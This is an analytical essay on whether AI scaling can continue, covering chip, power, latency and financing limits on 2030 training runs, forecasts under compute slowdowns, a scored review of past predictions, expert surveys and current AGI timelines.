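The more pressing problem is that customers need the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and paying users faced usage limits and outages. A May newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better chips and software have eased the pressure somewhat. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

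Training runs also can't grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. You estimates that 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would need around 100,000, less than 1% of the stock at the start of 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the stock doubles every year and reaches 20% after about five years. The run would then use about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,500 times as much as Grok 4. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and a hundredfold increase, the usual gap between earlier GPT generations, would take five years.

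### Power

The power a run needs depends on its chips. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, these needed 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower numerical precision to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long:

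27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW,

or about 6 gigawatts (GW). A later analysis that Epoch AI wrote with EPRI, an electricity research institute, put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have 30 GW of power for AI in 2030. The leading company might hold a third of it and use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives 8 GW. The 80% now looks optimistic, because Epoch AI has since reported that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI's power. A company that could spare only a third of its share would have 3.3 GW for the run, little more than half of what the run needs. It could train for longer or hold back other work for a few months, but that would be costly when customers are already short of capacity.

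Individual sites are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene 824 MW. These are estimates from satellite images and permits, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for site capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

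The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. No planned site comes close to 6 GW, but a company can split one training run across several sites. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of both Fairwater and a planned 1,750 MW site in New Mexico. With about 20% extra for cooling, the two would draw roughly 4.8 GW, though OpenAI would have to share Fairwater with Microsoft.

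Money can solve only part of the power problem. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas power stations for a cluster would add about 20% to the cost of its chips in 2024 and 40% by 2030, which AI companies could afford. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but connecting a new plant to the American grid took five years on average. Transmission lines took about ten years, and large transformers up to two. The grid is therefore close to a hard limit for a company that needs power next year, but mostly a cost for one that plans several years ahead or generates power on site. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

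### Signal delays

Even with unlimited chips, a training run takes a minimum amount of time. A model processes text in batches and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the layers one after another, and chips must exchange results at every layer. Each exchange takes a fraction of a millisecond, and adding chips does not shorten it.

The delay can be worked out roughly for the 2030 run. With 816 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million, the run has about 14 million batches. If the model has 500 layers and each adds 400 microseconds per batch, the delays total

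1.4 × 10⁷ × 500 × 0.0004 seconds ≈ 2.8 million seconds,

or about a month. That fits easily into a run of several months. Under the usual scaling rules, ten times the compute means about three times as many batches and half as many layers again, so the minimum time rises almost fivefold, to about five months. With a hundred times the compute it would be about two years. The limit is a hard one for a given design, but it lies beyond the limits on power and chips. Larger batches or fewer layers would push it further away.

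The distance between data centres matters less. Epoch AI calculated that centres on an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop could exchange updates 240 million times in 300 days, far more than this run requires.

### Money

New Carlisle has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. The 2030 run needs the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, 29 times as many, which would cost about $1 trillion at the same price. Epoch AI expects the computing power that a dollar buys to double every two years, so the cost would fall to about $250 billion by the end of 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a similar Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will cost $200 billion. The owner would use such a cluster for many runs, so each run would cost much less.

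After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, and they have since raised the total. The richest companies could therefore afford a $250 billion cluster. A further tenfold increase would cost around $2.5 trillion at 2030 prices, more than three times what the four planned to spend in 2026. There is thus enough money for the 2.6 tenfold increases in the 2030 target, but another would probably require cheaper chips or much higher revenue.

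Spending also cannot keep growing this fast for long. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If that growth continued, Anthropic alone would be spending more than $725 billion a year in just over two years. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

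Observers disagree about whether lenders will cover the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors were willing to lend against Anthropic's promise of long-term payments because suppliers such as Google and Broadcom took on part of the risk. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, and a total investment approaching $7 trillion by 2030. Its account introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power and have far less cash than Google. Both views could be right, since Anthropic can get a supplier's guarantee but not every company that wants to build can.

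How much developers can raise depends on what investors expect AI to earn. Epoch AI pointed out that the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so if AI could do much of their work, spending trillions on chips would make sense. If the next models disappoint, funding could run short long before electricity does. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that current trends could continue until the end of the decade, and named a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons they might not.

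### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. In the long run,

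growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency),

growth of efficiency = k × growth of experimental compute,

where γ and k are constants. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the horizon grows at γ × (1 + k) × g. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

This effect is much larger than it would be if methods improved independently of compute. If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year while methods kept tripling efficiency each year, growth in effective compute would slow by about a third. It would slow by 57% if progress in methods slowed in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

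In OpenAI's spending projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, the model forecasts that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would come after compute growth slows.

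Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts, but the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Some models had too little training text for their size, and adjusting for this removed part of the levelling off. If the rest is real, more compute will bring smaller gains than the forecast assumes, and the delays will be longer.

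The most important assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is that only compute limits the discovery of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this, since the most valuable improvements in their study helped mainly at large scale. The recent acceleration in Anthropic's models, which METR attributed mostly to help from AI, is evidence against it. If AI systems can find better methods without a matching increase in experiments, a shortage of chips or power would delay progress by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict. They acknowledge that their forecast holds only until AI can speed up its own development without more compute.

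## Forecasts, their results, and expert opinion

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is about the 2030s, so nobody can check it yet. But people on both sides of the scaling debate have made predictions since 2020, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed.

### Gwern's predictions

In 2020, Gwern predicted that neural networks would keep getting more intelligent as developers gave them more compute. He based this on the scaling curves, which GPT-3 had followed with no sign of bending. The prediction has broadly held, since GPT-4 and its successors are far more capable than GPT-3. But he gave no date or test score, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against him.

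In 2022, on GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern made more specific predictions for the next two years. He later added notes on how some of them had turned out.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models | Wrong. ChatGPT's success pushed them into releasing models, and Gwern calls this his most important mistake |
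| PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest "dense" transformer (one that uses all its parameters on every token) | No verdict from Gwern, but later giants such as Microsoft's MAI-2 Base use only a small part of the network for each token |
| Neural networks would start to displace older methods for analysing tables of data | Largely true in his judgement, though specialists in the older methods disagree |
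| The largest vision models would resist images altered to fool them, without special defences | Unproven, partly because researchers turned to smaller models |
| Models that keep learning after release would come naturally with scale | Supported by research, he says, but developers do not yet use it |
| Self-driving cars would make no major progress | No verdict from Gwern |

His worst mistake was about how companies would behave, so it isn't evidence against the scaling curves. The two predictions that depended most directly on scale, about altered images and continual learning, are still open after more than four years. The prediction about cars is hard to judge because it used a vague term. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has now driven more than 200 million miles, but whether its progress by mid-2024 was "major" is subjective.

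Gwern also expected at least one development that nobody had foreseen, perhaps in mathematics. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, about two months after his two-year forecast period ended. His guess was good, but it was tentative and he gave no probability.

### From predicted loss to test scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to turn the scaling laws into testable forecasts. He used Kaplan's laws to predict how far the loss would fall in larger models. He then took the relationship between loss and test scores across the eight GPT-3 models and extended it to those lower losses.

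To compare different kinds of test, he rescaled each score so that guessing counted as zero and the best possible result as one:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance).

For example, a score of 70% on a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%, becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.6. He grouped the tests into 11 categories and found that scores in most categories rose at similar rates, nearly in a straight line, as the logarithm of the loss fell. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and the adversarial test ANLI.

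He then extended the results with a straight line, which assumes that scores keep rising at the same rate, and with an S-shaped curve, which assumes that they slow down after the halfway point. Finnveden thought the S-curve more sensible but suspected that it would underestimate progress, because the data still looked straight. He had few points from beyond the bend in any curve, so he could not tell where the slowdown would start. He did not extrapolate ANLI because only the largest model had begun to improve on it.

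Finnveden thought it unlikely that a further hundredfold increase in compute would beat many of the benchmarks. GPT-4, which used about 70 times GPT-3's compute, is a fair test of that forecast. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage, and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, close to the human score. On WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles, the score rose from 77.7% to 87.5%, about 60% of the way to the human score of 94%. Finnveden was therefore too cautious about HellaSwag and roughly right about WinoGrande. GPT-4 also had better data and methods than GPT-3, so its scores do not show that his curves were right about the effect of scale alone.

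His method relied partly on Kaplan's account of how loss depends on parameters and data, which Chinchilla corrected in 2022. He later redrew his graph with newer scaling laws and larger models. His estimate of the text supply has held up better. He put Common Crawl at a little over a trillion tokens and thought that developers could find at least ten times as much. By 2024 the largest training sets had about 15 trillion tokens.

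Finnveden's most useful forecast was his qualitative guess that a language model could beat these benchmarks and still be much worse than people at many important tasks. GPT-4 almost matched people on HellaSwag, yet its time horizon on METR's tasks was under four minutes.

### The competition mathematics forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the forecasting company Hypermind. He chose four benchmarks and asked for the best score any system would reach on each by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions.

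The forecasters had good reason to expect slow progress on MATH. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created it, had tested GPT-2 models of several sizes. Making the model about 15 times larger raised its accuracy only from 5.4% to 6.9%, or roughly 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases:

(1.5 × 10⁹) × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that simply making models larger was an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning.

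| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of 50% on MATH until 2025, but Google's Minerva reached it three years early. Because of how Minerva did so, the result is doubtful evidence that experts underestimate scaling, although people have often cited it as proof.

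| Model | One attempt at each problem | Most common answer from many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | not reported |
| Minerva, 62 billion parameters | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Minerva is PaLM after further training on scientific papers and web pages that contain mathematics. PaLM was already hundreds of times larger than the biggest GPT-2 model but scored only 8.8%, close to what Hendrycks and colleagues' trend would have predicted. The extra training raised that to 33.6% with no change in size, and taking the most common answer from many attempts added another 17 points. The smaller Minerva easily beat the much larger PaLM. The extrapolation from model size was therefore about right, but the forecast failed because researchers found other ways to raise the score. Scale still helped with these methods, since the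 large Minerva beat the small one.

The miss was also this large partly because of luck. Google published Minerva's results at the end of June 2022, and the best published score until then had been 6.9%. If Steinhardt had set his deadline a week earlier, the forecast of 13% would have been too high.

### Marcus's wall

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws are generalisations from past results, like Moore's law, and may stop holding. He also argued that the laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from how well it understands them. He wrote that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that larger models were becoming more fluent without becoming trustworthy. He proposed combining neural networks with symbols, the explicit rules and variables of traditional programming.

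The suggestion that returns were about to diminish looked wrong almost at once. Google described PaLM and OpenAI released DALL-E 2 within about a month, and GPT-4 followed a year later. The long plateau in OpenAI's pretraining loss gives that suggestion some belated support, but the models' abilities kept growing throughout the plateau, which ended in 2026.

Marcus was closer to right about reliability. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was still far shorter at 80% success than at 50%. GPT-4's time horizons were far shorter at both success rates, so scale and training have reduced the problem but not removed it.

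Both sides can claim to have been right about symbols, because Marcus did not specify in his article how much of the work the symbolic part of a system would have to do. AI systems now routinely run code and use programs that check proofs, and Marcus regards such tools as the kind of hybrid he recommended. But in most of these systems a neural network writes the code and controls when it runs, and it learned to do so through the training that he doubted would be enough.

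He has since made some forecasts that are easier to check. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at about GPT-4's level, price wars, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. All of that happened. He also predicted no massive advance, but it is less clear whether he was right about that, since o1 appeared that autumn and scored about 16 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

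Marcus's central claim has no deadline. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he writes that his newsletter has held from the start that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), "and it hasn't". That is true so far, but the claim can't be proved wrong until somebody builds AGI. The bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022 was better defined. Marcus listed five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and said he would lose if AI could do at least three of them in 2029. Musk did not take the bet.

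### Alexander's bet on pictures

Alexander's bet of June 2022 had unusually clear terms. He and a reader called Vitor agreed on five prompts that required an image generator to depict several objects and their relationships correctly. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a system allowed ten pictures per prompt produced at least one fully correct picture for three of the five prompts.

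Alexander declared victory after only three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Google would not let the system draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Vitor and other readers disputed the substitution and some of the details, such as whether an object was where the prompt specified. Alexander accepted that he had declared victory too early and withdrew the claim.

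In July 2025 he reported that the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that spring, had managed all five prompts before the deadline. The prediction was therefore correct, though it took most of the three years rather than three months to come true.

It is less clear that he was right about the reason, since he had expected greater size alone to be enough. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's image generator predicts an image piece by piece, as the first DALL-E did, but is built into the language model. OpenAI did not publish the generator's size or training compute. The bet's outcome therefore shows that image models overcame this weakness within three years, but not how much of the improvement came from scale.

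### How much the record can settle

These cases are not a random sample. People retell the MATH forecast far more often than the same forecasters' prediction about altered images, which was too optimistic. Gwern expected scale to solve that problem too. A sceptic could compile a list of failures as long as the list of successes, and there is no complete register of predictions to check either list against.

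The cases are also less independent than they seem. PaLM was evidence against Marcus's article, and Google built Minerva by training PaLM further, so much of the early evidence that sceptics had been too cautious came from one research programme.

With those reservations, the record counts against anyone who said a particular ability would stay out of reach for the next few years. It gives less support to the view that scale produced these abilities, because the systems that settled the mathematics forecast and the bet on pictures had changed in method as well as in size. Someone predicting what AI will be able to do can count on such changes continuing, but someone deciding whether to pay for a hundred times more compute needs to know what the compute would do by itself. The controlled experiments are better evidence for that.

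### Surveys of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, published a survey in March 2025 that is now widely cited for doubts about scaling. About two-thirds of its 475 respondents were from universities. In the survey, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

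The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field. Academics also seldom have the compute to work on the largest models. The wording was open to interpretation, since some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning and longer reasoning among current approaches, while others may have had only larger pretraining runs in mind. The question was about AGI, not about whether larger models would keep improving.

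In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It defined AGI as a system better than the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

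Because of the condition, someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which would repeat the mathematics forecast's error.

### The AI100 report

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts took a more cautious view of scaling in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University publishes every five years. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021. The panel also finds that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and the compute that models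 use to answer.

*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) gives more of the panel's reasoning. The panel says that new high-quality data is running short and that the compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It adds that AI "is not yet paying its way", since its effects do not show up in economic statistics or company returns.

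This argument is about inputs and cost, and the estimates for 2030 support only part of it. Text is finite, but chips and power appear to allow training runs hundreds of times larger than Grok 4's. The panel's expectation of smaller models matches the views of one member, Sara Hooker, but the other members, including Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh, also put their names to it, so it is more than one person's opinion.

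The headline about running out of road overstates the report. Smith also lists its finding that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should bring as many surprises. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from the institute that also hosts AI100, concludes that AI's capability is not plateauing. The two publications differ more in emphasis than in substance, because the first is mainly about a method and the second about results.

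AI100's own history is a reason for modesty about forecasts. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news article on the study, says that a 2021 report expressed doubt that AI would develop common-sense reasoning, and that models like ChatGPT proved it wrong. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, told reporters that nobody had foreseen the success of large language models.

### Why both views can be true

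Scaling could keep producing better models without producing general intelligence. Transformer illustrates this with driving. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a licence with 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's system has needed hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. More driving keeps improving the system but doesn't teach it to learn from 50 hours. If general intelligence requires learning from so little experience, models could improve every year without reaching it.

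However, enough improvement might make the missing ability unnecessary. Transformer accepts that language models could reach AGI, by some definitions, before any of the alternatives work, and finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether general intelligence requires human-like learning.

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that increasing scale a hundredfold would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. When listeners took this to mean that progress would stall, he replied on X that "Scaling the current thing will keep leading to improvements", but that something important would still be missing. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to build one.

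LeCun is more dismissive of language models, and his company, AMI Labs, is developing his alternative. Both men argued for other approaches before they needed investors, so their financial interests do not explain their opinions. Those interests would, however, now make it hard for either man to change his mind.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a position between theirs and that of the strongest believers. In December 2025 he said on his company's podcast that the company put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that AGI would probably need both. That month he also said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of the final system and could be all of it. This view is convenient for Google, which has the money and chips to pursue both, but it is also a reasonable response to uncertainty about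 whether scaling alone will be enough.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more brings continuous and predictable gains. About a year later, in a talk that Marcus quotes, he bet that there was "another new architecture to find" that would improve on transformers as much as they had improved on LSTMs. Marcus presents this as a concession. The bet does contradict the idea that nobody needs to look for anything new, but Altman could expect a better architecture and still believe that the current one will keep improving with scale. A new design might even raise the returns to compute, as the transformer did. Both statements also give investors a reason to keep paying for data centres, which Altman needs them to do.

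Of the five, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, remains the firmest believer in scaling. He told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was improving steadily with more compute, as pretraining had, and he gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI in a data centre would be equivalent to a country of geniuses. In September he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he urged the industry to control the pace. Anthropic raises money on the expectation of rapid progress, so his confidence serves its interests. His call for restraint is harder to explain by self-interest, although slower development could also benefit a company near the lead.

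### Current timelines

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The group pushed its forecast dates back in late 2025, then brought them forward in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a system so good that an AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

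The main reason was that METR's time horizon had been growing faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo now assumed that it was doubling every four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland every four and a half. Both had earlier assumed five and a half. Growing from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to a month of work, or about 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. That would take until about May 2027 at four months per doubling, and until about May 2028 at the older rate of seven months.

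The group's model links the time horizon to effective compute, so it needs training compute to keep growing and methods to keep improving alongside it. The group expects growth in compute to slow as chips and money become harder to find. It also assumes that METR's tasks, most of which a program can check, are a good guide to real programming work. The forecast can still hold if growth in compute slows, as long as AI finds better methods quickly enough to make up for it. Whitfill and colleagues leave out that possibility, which is one reason their dates are later.
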